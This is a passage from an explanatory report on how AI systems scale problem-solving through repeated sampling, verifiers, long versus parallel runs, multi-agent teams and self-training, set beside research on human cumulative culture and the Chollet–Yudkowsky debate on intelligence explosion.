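A verifier that works well on easy problems can therefore be useless on hard ones. To keep accepted answers equally trustworthy when *p* falls a thousandfold, *f* must fall a thousandfold too. In the first example, adding a second verifier with the same 1% error rate would raise the share of accepted answers that are correct from 9% to 91%, but only if the two verifiers make independent mistakes. Two copies of the same model may well overlook the same flaw in an argument.

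This is largely why large searches have done best in mathematics and programming. A proof checker can test a formal proof with little computation and almost never accepts an invalid one, though people still have to make sure that the formal statement is the theorem they meant. A test suite can run thousands of times a day. But if the 1,099 accepted answers were proposed drugs that each needed a week in a laboratory, one laboratory would need 21 years to test them all and find the 100 that work. A search ten times larger would produce ten times as many false leads, and the laboratory would test them no faster.

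Without a verifier, a system can take a vote and return its most common answer. Suppose a model gives the right answer 20% of the time, one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, and scattered wrong answers otherwise. A hundred samples will almost certainly include the right answer, but the vote will usually choose the most common wrong one, and a thousand samples will make that mistake nearly certain. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) measured this gap using existing records of a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, answering 500 mathematics problems 256 times each. The right answer appeared at least once for 88% of the problems, but the vote was right for only 45% and stopped improving after about 64 samples. Current models are far more capable, so these percentages are out of date, but the same problem arises whenever a model's most likely answer is wrong.

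Knowing whether an answer is right also helps a system decide whether to keep looking. On Humanity's Last Exam, repeated submission added 25 points when McFadyen and colleagues told the models whether each answer was correct, and 9 points without that feedback. On FrontierMath the difference was not statistically significant, perhaps because models can check their calculations there by running code.

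### Many short attempts or one long one

So far each attempt has been all or nothing. Suppose instead that a model can check each step of a proof before it goes on. If the proof needs ten steps and the model gets each one right 10% of the time, a complete attempt without checking succeeds with probability 0.1^10, or one in ten billion. With checking, the model needs about ten tries per step, or 100 in all. Each try covers only a tenth of the proof, so the total work is about the same as ten complete attempts, a billionth of the work needed without checking.

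The checks don't have to be perfect. If each one wrongly accepts 1% of bad steps, about 92% of accepted steps are right, and the chance that all ten steps in a proof are right is about 42%. If a verifier with the same error rate checked only complete proofs, one in 100 million of the proofs it accepted would be valid.

The example favours step-by-step work in one respect, because every valid step in it is also useful. Mathematicians can prove any number of true lemmas that don't help with the theorem they want to prove, and a proof checker can't identify which ones those are. Somebody has to judge whether a partial result is progress, and that judgement is closer to what people mean by good thinking than to search.

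The calculation shows why one long chain of reasoning can beat many short ones. In a long chain, the model can build on what it has established and go back when it notices a mistake, whereas a new attempt starts from nothing. Many short attempts are better when the problem needs one lucky idea, or when a bad start tends to spoil everything after it. They also finish sooner because they run at the same time.

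McFadyen and colleagues compared using the largest token budget for each benchmark on one run with dividing it among ten shorter runs. They counted a task as solved if any run solved it.

| Benchmark | One long run | Ten short runs |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% |
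| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 50.1% | 78.4% |

Ten runs had a big advantage only on the last two benchmarks, where the model answers questions without tools. In the other three, the model has to work something out over many steps, and a run that ends too early achieves nothing. Splitting the budget became worthwhile at around 219,000 total tokens on Humanity's Last Exam and at 9 to 10 million on FrontierMath.

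On every benchmark, newer models gained less from using ten short runs instead of one long one. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 did better with the long run. Six models and 12 problems are too few to establish a general rule, but if the models had improved mainly through parallel attempts, the newest would not be expected to benefit least from dividing their budget.

Long runs have limits as well. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) estimates them by comparing results on the same tasks at successively larger token budgets and finding the last increase that brings a statistically significant gain. For Qwen3-235B, an open-weight Chinese model, the estimated limit on search tasks was 112,000 tokens. The true limit may be somewhat higher, because the method misses gains too small to detect in the sample.

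### How people divide a search

Human research is also a parallel search, and for most of history nobody organised it. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently, including calculus and natural selection. The sociologist Robert Merton later argued that such discoveries are the norm in science. He thought that many discoveries that seem to have been made only once had other people working towards them, who gave up when they saw the result in print.

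The formula for pass@k helps to interpret such lists. If *k* researchers each have a small chance *p* of making a discovery, the expected number of discoverers is *kp*. When this number is 0.1, about 5% of the discoveries that get made have more than one discoverer, and when it is 1, about 42% do. Frequent multiples would therefore mean that many discoveries were likely by the time they happened, and that the individual discoverer mattered less than the number of people who were ready to make the discovery. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because two inventions may count as one or as two depending on how specifically one describes them. A list of multiples also doesn't show how many discoveries had only one discoverer.

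When everybody tries the same approach, much of the effort is wasted. The philosopher Philip Kitcher analysed this problem in 1990, calling it the division of cognitive labour. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hundred chemists can pursue either of two methods. The better method has a 60% chance of success if all of them use it and 55% if half do. The worse one has a 25% chance if half use it. If the two methods succeed or fail independently, splitting the group raises the overall chance from 60% to 66%. But a chemist who only wants to use the most promising method will never choose the worse one. Kitcher suggested that less noble motives such as ambition can help, because a chemist may prefer the method with fewer rivals for the credit. The developer of an AI system can instead assign half the agents to each method, provided that someone has thought of both.

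Communication can undo a good division of labor. Another philosopher, Kevin Zollman, simulated scientists who repeatedly choose between two treatments and learn from their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to. Groups in which everybody hears everything settle faster, but they are more likely to settle on the worse treatment. A few unlucky early results can lead everyone to abandon the better treatment, and then nobody collects the evidence that would correct the mistake. In a sparser network, some scientists keep using the better treatment long enough to discover that it is better. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor later showed that the effect occurs only under some settings of Zollman's model, mainly when the group is small and the two treatments are hard to tell apart. Restricting communication is therefore not good advice in general, but the effect may still matter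 here because this report is concerned with hard problems.

*Navigating Epistemic Monocultures in AI-Driven Science* (Fazelpour, O'Brien and Rubin, 2026) simulates 100 researchers who take advice from a common AI system. They work on a problem made up of 20 yes-or-no decisions, where the value of each decision depends on others. The AI system could advise on ten of the decisions, and it told everyone to copy the current leader. This advice reduced the variety of approaches by about a quarter on average, but it still improved the final result when researchers could settle those ten decisions separately from the rest and asked for advice in moderation. When the two halves of the problem were closely linked, the advice helped little or not at all, and heavy use made the result worse. Advice fitted to each researcher's other decisions worked much better.

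The "AI" in this simulation only broadcasts the leader's choices, so the experiment is about the effects of broadcasting. It is therefore relevant to a large group of agents with a shared message board, where one agent's promising partial result can reach thousands of others within seconds.

### Teams of agents

Anthropic described an early system of this kind in 2025. A lead agent broke a research question into parts and gave them to subagents, which searched the web at the same time and reported back. On the company's own tests, the system scored 90.2% higher than a single agent running the same model as the lead agent. Anthropic also reported that the number of tokens used explained 80% of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts online.

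These two figures don't show that more computation explains nearly all of the difference in performance. The 80% is a share of variation, so Lewontin's objection applies, and tokens would have accounted for a smaller share in a sample with more varied models. The 90.2% doesn't separate the benefit of teamwork from the benefit of a bigger budget. By Anthropic's count, teams typically used about 15 times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and single agents about 4 times as many, so a team had nearly four times a single agent's budget.

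*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four types of team, using nine models and six kinds of task. The single agent got more rounds of work to keep the budgets roughly equal. In the independent team, the agents didn't communicate, and their answers were joined together at the end. In the centralised team, a lead agent assigned the work and checked it. In the decentralised team, all the agents talked to one another. The hybrid team combined the centralised and decentralised designs.

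| Task | Best team against a single agent | Worst team against a single agent |
|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | +2% | −19% |
| Software repair | −2% | −15% |
| Planning in Minecraft | −39% | −70% |

All the changes are relative. In financial analysis, for instance, success rose from 35% to 63% with a centralised team. The traces show why the results differ so much. To answer a question about a merger, separate agents can read regulatory filings, news and accounts at the same time. Making a wall in Minecraft requires looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the wall, in that order. One team assigned an agent to research the recipe and another to check the inventory, which every agent could already see, so only the third agent did anything necessary.

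Teams also tended to do worse than a single agent when the single agent already succeeded more than about 45% of the time, because there was less left to gain and the coordination overhead stayed the same. That threshold is an average across models up to GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the statistical model behind it explains only 37% of the variation in results, so it's only a rough guide for current systems. But the same statistical model correctly predicted the best arrangement for 87% of the cases held back from the analysis, which suggests that the type of task is a fairly good indicator of whether a team will help.

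Kim and colleagues also report that independent agents amplified errors 17.2 times and centralised ones 4.4 times. These numbers are estimates of the extra work that coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks at only 1.1 to 1.3 times the rate of single agents.

The experiment joined the answers of each independent team's members without comparing them or selecting the best one, so the teams' poor results don't count against parallel sampling either. The arithmetic of verifiers already gives us reason to avoid making many attempts without selection. A search that runs independent attempts through a proof checker does select among them, and it could succeed on tasks where these teams failed.

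Communication takes more effort as teams grow. Ten agents who all talk to one another form 45 pairs, and 10,000 agents form almost 50 million. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026), whose title alludes to a classic book on why adding programmers to a late project makes it later, reviews earlier attempts to add more agents. It lists coordination overhead, repetitive output and a lack of diversity among the reasons the extra agents stopped helping.

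### Why copies of one model fail together

Copies of a model have the same knowledge and the same gaps. Given the same instructions, they differ only in which tokens are randomly sampled, so running 10,000 copies won't produce an approach that one copy would never generate.

The copies can favour the same answers without influencing one another. Bay and Yearick compared separate sessions in which the same model answered the same problems and found almost no correlation between attempts beyond what the difficulty of each problem explained. The attempts are like throws of one loaded die, which are independent but favour the same numbers. In the mathematics records described above, 256 answers to a problem were typically about as varied as a set of 13 different answers, each equally common.

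Suppose a model solves problems of a certain type on 0.1% of attempts on average. If that rate held for every problem, 10,000 attempts at a problem would almost always solve it. But if the model succeeds on 0.2% of attempts at half the problems and never solves the other half because of a blind spot, 10,000 attempts at each problem would solve only half of them, and so would ten million. If a second model had the same average but unrelated blind spots, the two could split the 10,000 attempts equally and solve about 75% of the problems.

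In practice, different models are more alike than this. Bay and Yearick cite a study of nine AI models that acted as judges, whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. The standard correction for correlated votes divides the number of votes, *n*, by 1 + (*n* − 1)ρ, where ρ is the correlation, so the nine judges were equivalent to about two independent ones. A likely reason for the correlation is that developers train their models on much the same text.

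In *Human-AI Synergy Supports Collective Creative Search*, Li, Marjieh and colleagues (2026) tested the value of variety with a game. Players tried to guess a hidden word, such as "compass", and each guess received a score for how close its meaning was to the target's. A game had ten rounds of ten guesses, and each later round began with the best guess from the round before. The players in a game were all people, all copies of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, or a random mixture of the two.

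Groups of copies did worst, with an average best score of 65, and the mixed groups did best, with 88. The copies kept guessing close to the hint, even when its score was poor. Only 37% of their guesses in a game were distinct words, compared with 58% in the mixed groups. People tended to try something new when the hint was bad and to stay close when it was good. The copies performed much better in mixed groups than among themselves, while the people did about as well as in all-human groups. The people seem to have supplied fresh starting points, which the copies then exploited. The human groups caught up with the mixed ones by the last two rounds, so mixing mainly helped groups find good answers sooner.

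Adding a second AI model also helped, but not as much. Groups that mixed Gemini with GPT-5.1 scored 73, while GPT-5.1 alone scored 64. As in the example of the two models with different blind spots, neither model was better than the other, but the combination beat both.

Other AI groups might show more variety than this one. Gemini 2.5 Flash was a small, cheap model even by 2025 standards, and it was instructed only to give a one-word guess. A harness could have each agent start from a different idea, or forbid guesses near the hint. Zollman's results suggest that, on hard problems, it would also help to keep communicating agents apart for a while. The game does show that sharing the best result so far isn't enough when every player reacts to it in the same way. Sharing itself was not the problem, since people who shared their best guesses scored higher than people who played all ten rounds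 alone.

### When search trains the next model

A developer can train a model on the solutions its search has found and then search again. *NOVA* (Avestimehr, Duffy and Médard, 2026) analyses a mathematical model of this loop. In each round, an AI system generates candidates and a verifier accepts some of them. The system then trains on all the candidates accepted so far, which changes what it generates next.

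If the verifier sometimes accepts wrong candidates, false discoveries make up a growing share of what it accepts as new, correct results become rarer. Suppose that at first 10% of candidates are right and new, and 90% are wrong. A verifier that accepts 1% of wrong candidates lets in about one false discovery for every eleven real ones. Later, after the system has found the easy results, only 0.1% of its candidates are right and new, while 90% are still wrong and the rest repeat old discoveries. The same verifier now lets in nine false discoveries for every real one. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the contamination trap. Training makes the problem worse, since the system learns from its false discoveries and may then produce more of them.

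Even with a perfect verifier, early successes can crowd out alternatives. If each round of training doubles the odds of an accepted idea relative to an untried one, the odds shift by a factor of about a million after 20 rounds. The untried idea may have been within reach at the start. The NOVA model's remedy is to keep pulling the system back towards a fixed starting point, for example by mixing the original training data into each round. This guarantees that no idea within reach at the start becomes vanishingly rare.

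However, it can't bring in ideas that were out of reach from the beginning. If training never gives the system a chance of producing something it couldn't produce before, the first version could already have made every discovery the system will ever make. Avestimehr and colleagues call this the exploration barrier. Taken literally, it hardly applies to language models, because they give almost any text some tiny probability. In practice, they reach the barrier when *p* becomes too small for the budget.

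Even discoveries within the system's reach take more attempts as they accumulate. NOVA assumes that a few results are easy to find and the rest are progressively harder, with the probability of finding the *j*th result proportional to *j* to the power −α, where α is greater than 1. The number of attempts needed for *D* different discoveries then grows as *D* to the power α. With α = 2, twice as many discoveries take four times as many attempts, because a growing share of attempts finds old results again.

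These are theorems about a simplified process, and nobody has measured α for mathematics or any other science. The weakest part is the model of training, in which training only shifts probability among a fixed set of candidates. A network that learns a general technique from one proof may be able to prove theorems that its first version would practically never have reached, and how often that happens is an empirical question. Avestimehr and colleagues mention other ways past the barrier, including combining old results into new candidates and taking suggestions from human experts. A single suggestion that raised *p* from one in a billion to one in a thousand would reduce the number of attempts needed by a factor of a million.

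## How human ability depends on inherited knowledge

Most of the suggestions that turn a hopeless problem into an easy one come from people who died long ago. A child can learn long division in a week but would almost certainly never have invented it. Joseph Henrich, an anthropologist at Harvard, argues in *How Culture Made Us Uniquely Human* (2023) that this inheritance, rather than individual brainpower, explains why humans have been so successful. In this process, called cumulative culture, each generation inherits a body of knowledge, recombines and filters it, and passes on a larger and more useful version.

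### Explorers, ash and cassava

In 1854 Lieutenant Isaac Strain led 27 Americans into the rainforest of Darién, in Panama, to look for a canal route. They were experienced frontiersmen with ample supplies, but they ignored the advice of the Cuna people who lived there. When their fishhook broke, they could no longer catch fish, and they failed to make the spears, traps and canoes that the Cuna made routinely. The Cuna signaled with drums, but Strain's men fired guns, and the high-pitched sound didn't carry through the forest. They poisoned themselves with plants and a toad, and most of them survived on palm nuts that dissolved their teeth. Six men died before a British survey team, with Cuna canoes and guides, rescued the rest.

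The expedition comes close to an ablation because the men were capable adults who knew almost nothing about the area. It is imperfect because they still had plenty of inherited knowledge, though much of it suited other places. They also had only weeks to learn what the Cuna had learned over centuries, and stories about explorers who coped are less memorable. The case therefore shows that intelligence and motivation could not replace the missing knowledge in time, but it doesn't show how long a bright group would have needed.

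Some inherited techniques are hard to work out even with plenty of time. Bitter cassava, a South American root crop, contains compounds that release cyanide. Amazonian cooks traditionally scrape, grate and wash the roots, then leave the pulp for a couple of days before baking it. Boiling alone removes most of the bitterness and prevents immediate poisoning, but the remaining cyanide can damage health over several years. A cook who left out a step as a test would get a pleasant meal, save hours of work and reasonably conclude that the step was useless.

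Henrich describes a similar case with corn. Traditional recipes in the Americas add wood ash to cornmeal. The ash is alkaline and releases niacin, a vitamin that prevents the disease pellagra and that the body can't otherwise get from the corn. When researchers asked people why they added ash, people said it was just their custom and wasn't necessary.

In both cases, a person who kept only the steps she could justify would do worse than one who copied everything. The practices could have spread without anyone understanding them if some families happened to use them, stayed healthier and were imitated. This is plausible, but nobody recorded how either practice began. Individual reasoning is of some use here, since chemists can now explain both practices, but they needed a great deal of inherited chemistry to do it.

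### The collective brain

In *Innovation in the collective brain*, Muthukrishna and Henrich (2016) apply the same idea to invention. They argue that an invention rarely depends on a particular genius, just as a thought doesn't depend on a particular neuron. New ideas come mostly from accidents, combinations of existing ideas and small improvements. For example, at least 22 people had invented incandescent lightbulbs before Edison and Swan. Charles Goodyear discovered how to harden rubber when some of it touched a hot stove, but he recognised what he had found because he already knew about a rubber company's problems with the material.

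In "Innovation in the Collective Brain", Michael Muthukrishna and Joseph Henrich argue that the rate of innovation depends on three things. Sociality is how many other people a person can learn from, which increases with population and with contact between groups. Transmission fidelity is how accurately people copy what others know. Cultural variance is how much people's ideas and their attempts at copying differ.

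A model that Henrich published in 2004 shows how these fit together. Everyone tries to copy the most skilled person of the previous generation. On average they fall short by an amount α, so higher fidelity means a smaller α. But their results vary, with a spread β, and a few learners may surpass their teacher. With the particular bell-like curve that Henrich chose, the best of *N* learners is expected to exceed the average learner by β times the natural logarithm of *N*. The highest skill in the population therefore changes in each generation by

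$$\Delta z = \beta \ln N - \alpha$$

If α is five times β, the population needs about 148 learners to maintain its skill, and a population of 50 gradually loses it. If better teaching reduces α by a fifth, or if β rises by a quarter, 55 learners are enough. Harder skills are presumably harder to copy, so α should rise as skill improves, and progress stops when α reaches β ln *N*.

The calculation resembles parallel search, since many learners make an attempt and the next generation keeps the best attempt. It also assumes that learners can tell who is best, which amounts to having a good verifier. The best result grows with the logarithm of the number of learners, *N*, so ten times as many learners improve it by only 2.3 times the spread.

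In simulations reported in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, populations that already learned from one another developed large brains and social learning under a wide range of conditions once copying was more than 85% accurate. Populations that began with mostly solitary learners needed close to 100% accuracy. The simulations were designed to make social learning difficult, so these thresholds may be too high. In real societies, teaching, writing and simpler methods help people copy more accurately.

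*What Makes Us Smart?* (Henrich and Muthukrishna, 2023) describes an analysis of US patents from 1880 to 1940. More populous counties produced more patents per person, and the effect was stronger in counties with a greater diversity of surnames, a rough measure of cultural diversity. People with the same surname also patented more if they lived in a more diverse county. Because inventive people may have moved to such places, the analysts also studied immigration caused by events such as famines and new railways.

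Inherited knowledge also changes how well a person does on reasoning tests. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite a Norwegian reform that extended compulsory schooling from seven years to nine and raised IQ by an estimated 3.7 points per extra year. Among the Tsimane, an indigenous people in Bolivia, IQ scores rose strongly with age in children who had access to schools but not at all in those who didn't.

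Knowing other ideas can help someone notice a solution. Researchers gave wild chimpanzees honey inside a log with holes in it. Chimpanzees from communities that used dipping sticks made sticks and got the honey. Those from communities that didn't use them failed, and in a later version of the experiment they ignored or threw away a stick that the researchers had left in a hole.

### Pacific islands and the population dispute

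Islands are a good place to test the effect of population because the sea limits contact with outsiders. In *Population size predicts technological complexity in Oceania*, Kline and Boyd compared the fishing equipment of ten Pacific societies around the time of early European contact and found that islands with small populations had less complicated tools. The number of tool types ranged from 13 in Malekula to 71 in Hawaii. Muthukrishna and Henrich point out that islands with more contact also tended to have more tools. The pattern fits the model well, but ten societies are a small sample, and Hawaii was far more populous than the others.

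Vaesen, Collard and colleagues argued in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that this explanation fails for prehistory. According to Leiden University's *population size fails to explain the evolution of complex culture* (2016), they found no data showing that modern human behaviour emerged while populations were growing, or that population size directly influences the rate of innovation. They also disputed the example of Tasmania, where a small population was supposed to have lost technology after rising seas cut it off from Australia. Tasmanians lost simple bone tools but later made more complex things, including canoes and clothes.

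Studies of living and recent hunter-gatherers also support the critics. *Expanding the causal menu* describes several surveys in which the risk of running out of food predicted toolkit complexity better than population density did. It also quotes a review by Collard and others, which found that more than two thirds of tests did not support the population hypothesis. Two Inuit groups in Greenland had complex equipment even though each could draw on only a few hundred people.

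Defenders of the model, including Henrich, replied that *N* is the number of people who share information, which may differ greatly from a census count. Hunter-gatherer groups on a continent may learn from neighbours hundreds of kilometres away, so counting the members of one group can underestimate *N*. This is a fair reading of the model, and it explains why islands might give clearer results. But it also makes the hypothesis harder to refute. Whenever the census population fails to predict a group's tools, a defender can say that the number of people sharing information was different, and nobody can check this for most prehistoric groups because their contact with others can't be measured.

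Farming societies give the hypothesis more support. Collard, Ruttle and colleagues (2013), in *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies*, studied 40 groups of farmers and herders and found that larger populations had both more kinds of tools and more complex ones. This is some of the better evidence for the hypothesis, though Collard also co-wrote the best-known criticism of it.

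Laboratory results are also mixed. Muthukrishna and Henrich cite three sets of experiments in which people improved at difficult tasks over successive "generations" if they could learn from more predecessors. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, by contrast, participants' paper planes flew further over the generations when each person had one predecessor's design to copy, but not when they had two or four, possibly because they couldn't keep track of them all.

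Population size is therefore probably one influence among several, and a weak guide to any particular episode in prehistory. The dispute is about why some societies accumulated more knowledge than others, and human ability depends on inherited knowledge either way. A Greenland hunter still learned to make his equipment from other people, even if there were only a few hundred of them.

### The burden of knowledge

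Every newborn starts from nothing, so the more a society knows, the longer it takes anyone to catch up. The economist Benjamin Jones called this the burden of knowledge in a 2009 paper. He argued that innovators can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower part of their field. Those who specialise then need colleagues who know the other parts.

Jones looked for these responses in patent records. He measured training by the age at which inventors received their first patent, specialisation by how often they changed technical fields between patents, and teamwork by the number of inventors on each patent. Over time, inventors got their first patent at an older age, changed fields less often and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more to learn, but the age at first patent hardly differed between fields.

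Cheaper communication could also have made teams larger, but it doesn't as easily explain why they were largest where inventors had the most to learn. The lack of an age difference between fields is a bigger problem for the theory. Jones's explanation was that people choose their fields, and those who enter a field with more to learn can specialise more narrowly until training takes about as long as it does elsewhere.

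Better teaching can offset some of the burden. Muthukrishna and Henrich note that societies with complex technology teach more than small-scale ones do, but that formal education has still become longer. Specialisation also makes it harder to solve problems that need ideas from two fields. Someone who once could have known both must now find a colleague, explain the problem and understand the answer. A single model trained on both fields can skip that exchange.

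### Chollet's argument and Yudkowsky's reply

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who later designed the ARC puzzles, cited humans' dependence on culture to argue against an intelligence explosion. In such an explosion, an AI system slightly better than humans would design a better one, which would design a better one still, until machines were far more intelligent than humans. Eliezer Yudkowsky answered him passage by passage in *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded.

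Chollet's argument has roughly five premises:

1. Intelligence is always specialised for particular problems, so general intelligence doesn't exist.
2. A human brain doesn't develop human intelligence outside human culture.
3. People with exceptional IQs don't have exceptional power or achievements in proportion.
4. Most human intelligence is in books, tools and institutions, so the environment limits what people can do, and their brains don't.
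5. Civilisation as a whole produces advances such as AI, at a fairly steady pace, and no individual can do so alone.

He concluded that a smarter individual mind would gain little on its own, and that even a superhuman AI couldn't build an AI greater than itself.

**Specialised intelligence.** Chollet relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, according to which no method does better than chance when averaged over all possible problems. Yudkowsky replied that nobody has to solve all possible problems, because the real world is full of regularities. Suppose someone has to predict a coin that may be biased. One method always gives heads a 73% chance, which is ideal for one particular coin. Another, Laplace's rule of succession, starts at 50% and learns from the results. After *h* heads and *t* tails it gives heads a chance of

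$$\frac{h + 1}{h + t + 2}$$

so after 150 heads and 75 tails the chance is about 67%. This rule soon does well on a coin with any bias and loses very little on a fair one. A person is more general still, because she can also notice that heads and tails are strictly alternating, while Laplace's rule keeps predicting about 50%. Chollet is right that intelligence is relative to a range of problems, but some minds can handle a much wider range than others.

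**The need for culture.** Chollet's evidence was that children who grow up in the wild never develop human intelligence. He admitted that such evidence is scarce, and abandoned children have usually suffered from more than a lack of culture. Yudkowsky accepted that children need human company but denied that their intelligence must therefore come from outside. The part of the brain that handles vision also fails to develop without light, yet light doesn't contain the instructions for building it. Evolution could rely on both light and other people being present.

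Chimpanzees raised in human homes have learned some signs and household habits, but not a human language or a trade. Henrich, who stresses the importance of culture, also reports that children are much better than other apes at learning from others. Culture and the human brain each achieve little without the other, so their effects interact, as those of search and tools do. Human ability does depend on inherited knowledge, but that dependence doesn't show that brains matter less than culture.

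Yudkowsky often compared humans with chimpanzees, and asked why Chollet's arguments wouldn't equally prove that humans can't be much smarter than chimps. This is a good test of an argument that claims to rule out large differences in general, but we can't use it to predict how large the next difference will be. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, argues that the gap between chimps and modern humans is in an important sense a step from zero to one, which can't happen again. If most of that gap came from acquiring language and cumulative culture, a better brain would gain less in a species that already had both.

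**Exceptional people.** Chollet is partly right, since being twice as clever doesn't make anyone twice as powerful. But Yudkowsky pointed out that human brains all have nearly the same design. If a new mental ability needed ten genes that each occurred in half the population, only about one person in a thousand would have all ten, which is too few for evolution to refine the ability. The best human brains may therefore be only slightly better than average compared with what is possible, so we can learn little about minds outside the human range from the careers of exceptional people.

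His main example was AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. In three days it surpassed players who had inherited the whole human tradition of the game, which no human could have done alone. The example refutes the general claim that superhuman ability requires inherited human knowledge. It is weaker evidence about science, because the rules of Go always determine who won and a computer can play millions of games. We also can't tell from the result how much of the program's advantage came from learning more from each game and how much came from playing so many.

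Much of what one might call human thinking plainly takes place outside the brain, in books and computers, but brains can still be a bottleneck. Yudkowsky imagined speeding up AI researchers' brains a thousandfold while leaving most of their other resources alone. He guessed that research might go 50 times faster, compared with at most five times faster if the researchers instead got computers that were a thousand times as fast. These numbers are guesses, but if brains were no bottleneck at all, speeding them up wouldn't speed up research, which is hard to believe. Chollet's premise about external intelligence therefore fails in its strong form, which says that brains are no bottleneck at all, and his conclusion depends on this premise more than on any of his others.

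**Civilisation and the individual.** No one person could have built modern AI, but Yudkowsky argued that a single agent can sometimes go much further than a civilisation that has worked hard on the same problem, as chess and Go programs had already done. He also cited a chess match in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of players who coordinated online under the guidance of four chess masters. One game is weak evidence, and Kasparov had inherited centuries of chess theory. But his opponents could read the same books, and their numbers didn't make up for the difference in skill.

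Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent scientific progress had been linear, but he blamed bureaucracy and the limits of human brains, which have to relearn everything in each generation. A machine doesn't have to relearn knowledge that a developer can copy into it. It may still face delays from experiments, equipment and institutions, so Chollet's point about bottlenecks retains some force.

### Why brains still differ

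Even if every achievement depends on culture, some people can be more likely to achieve things than others. Muthukrishna and Henrich ask why, in a population of millions, only Newton and Leibniz discovered calculus. They accept that individual differences matter, but think that access to ideas accounts for much of them. They also cite a correlation of only 0.20 between IQ and creativity, so IQ accounts for about 4% of the variation in creativity scores. That correlation comes from comparing humans with one another on tests of creativity, so we can't use it to predict what a much better brain would do with the same inherited knowledge.

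Individual ability also matters in Henrich's model. People who learn better lose less when they copy, which makes α smaller. Muthukrishna and Henrich list better learning abilities among the causes of higher fidelity. In the earlier example, where α was five times β, reducing α by a fifth improves the next generation's best result as much as making the population about 2.7 times as large.

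## What AI models gain from human knowledge

When a developer copies a trained model, the copy has all the original's knowledge. In Henrich's equation, this reduces both α, the amount by which learners fall short of their teacher, and β, the spread among learners, to zero, so copying by itself neither loses knowledge nor adds any. Anything new has to come from what the copies read, try and pass to one another.

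An AI system can gain knowledge in three ways. Training stores knowledge in the weights, the billions of adjustable numbers inside the network. An agent can also read papers and web pages while it works. Finally, copies of a system can exchange knowledge through messages, shared files or further training.

A model's weights store an imprecise record of far more text than anyone could read. The model can therefore connect distant fields without looking anything up, but it may also misremember a theorem or invent a reference. A document gives an agent the exact text, but the agent has to find it and will lose it at the end of the run unless the harness saves it. Copies of a model can also share results that nobody outside the system knows yet, but they can spread mistakes just as easily.

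An experimenter can easily stop a model from reading or exchanging information, but removing the knowledge in its weights requires training another model. A few groups have recently done this by training models on old books.

### Hinton on copies that learn together

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued since 2023 that exchange between copies gives digital networks a huge advantage over brains. Suppose a thousand identical copies each read different books. Each copy works out how its weights should change to predict its own books better. The copies then average these changes, and all of them apply the average:

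$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} - \eta\,\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} g_i$$

Here *w* is the weights, *n* is the number of copies, η is a small step size, and *g*ᵢ is the gradient, the direction in which copy *i*'s error grows fastest. The copies stay identical, and each has learned from all thousand sets of books after reading only one set.

People can't share knowledge by copying connection strengths, because no two brains have the same wiring and the strengths from one would be useless in another. They have to put what they know into sentences, which Hinton estimates carry about a hundred bits of information each. A large network can share around a trillion numbers in one step. At 16 bits per number, that is as many bits as 160 billion sentences, which would take a person about 25,000 years to say at one sentence every five seconds.

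That comparison overstates the machines' advantage, though. If the copies read ten million tokens between them before each exchange, the text contains at most about 170 million bits. The update is nearly 100,000 times bigger than the text that produced it, so very little of it can be new information. It is fairer to compare the amount of reading. Someone who read for eight hours a day for 60 years would get through about 3.5 billion tokens. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on about 36 trillion, or roughly 10,000 such lifetimes of reading. Averaging the updates lets a single network absorb all that in months.

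Hinton's mechanism also works only during training. Once a company releases a model, the weights normally stay fixed, so ten thousand agents working on a problem can't merge what they have learned. They exchange written messages, as people do, but faster. An agent that discovers why an approach fails has to explain it in words, unless the developer later trains a new model on the transcripts. Hinton's argument therefore explains well how one model comes to know so much, but it explains less about how agents share discoveries during a search.

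### Libraries, markets and models

If most of what a model knows comes from other people's writing, it may be a mistake to think of it as a mind. *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, Science, 2025) argues that large models are a way for people to use information that other people have accumulated, and that calling them intelligent agents is a basic misconception.

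The thesis treats AI models as a cultural technology, like writing, print and internet search. It also compares them with social institutions such as markets and bureaucracies, which also reduce a mass of information to something manageable. A price, for example, summarises what thousands of buyers and sellers know, and a shopper can act on it without knowing why it went up. Someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter similarly draws on what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

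Shalizi (2025), in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*, calls AI models a new form of information retrieval. He borrows a distinction from the historian Jacques Barzun, for whom intelligence belongs to a living individual and dies with her, while intellect is intelligence that a society has stored in shared forms such as the alphabet. Shalizi thinks models offer access to stored intellect, and he denies that they are reasoning systems.

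The thesis implies that models should do worst on anything truly new, and their output may give no sign that they are failing. *AI as social technology* (Farrell and Shalizi, 2026), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, describes models as coarse-grainings, which are simplified representations that keep some features of a complicated thing and drop the rest. A statistical model that does well on average gives up accuracy in rare situations to gain it in common ones. Most of the essay is about bureaucracy and political power, but this point applies directly to open problems, since the training text contains no answer to them.

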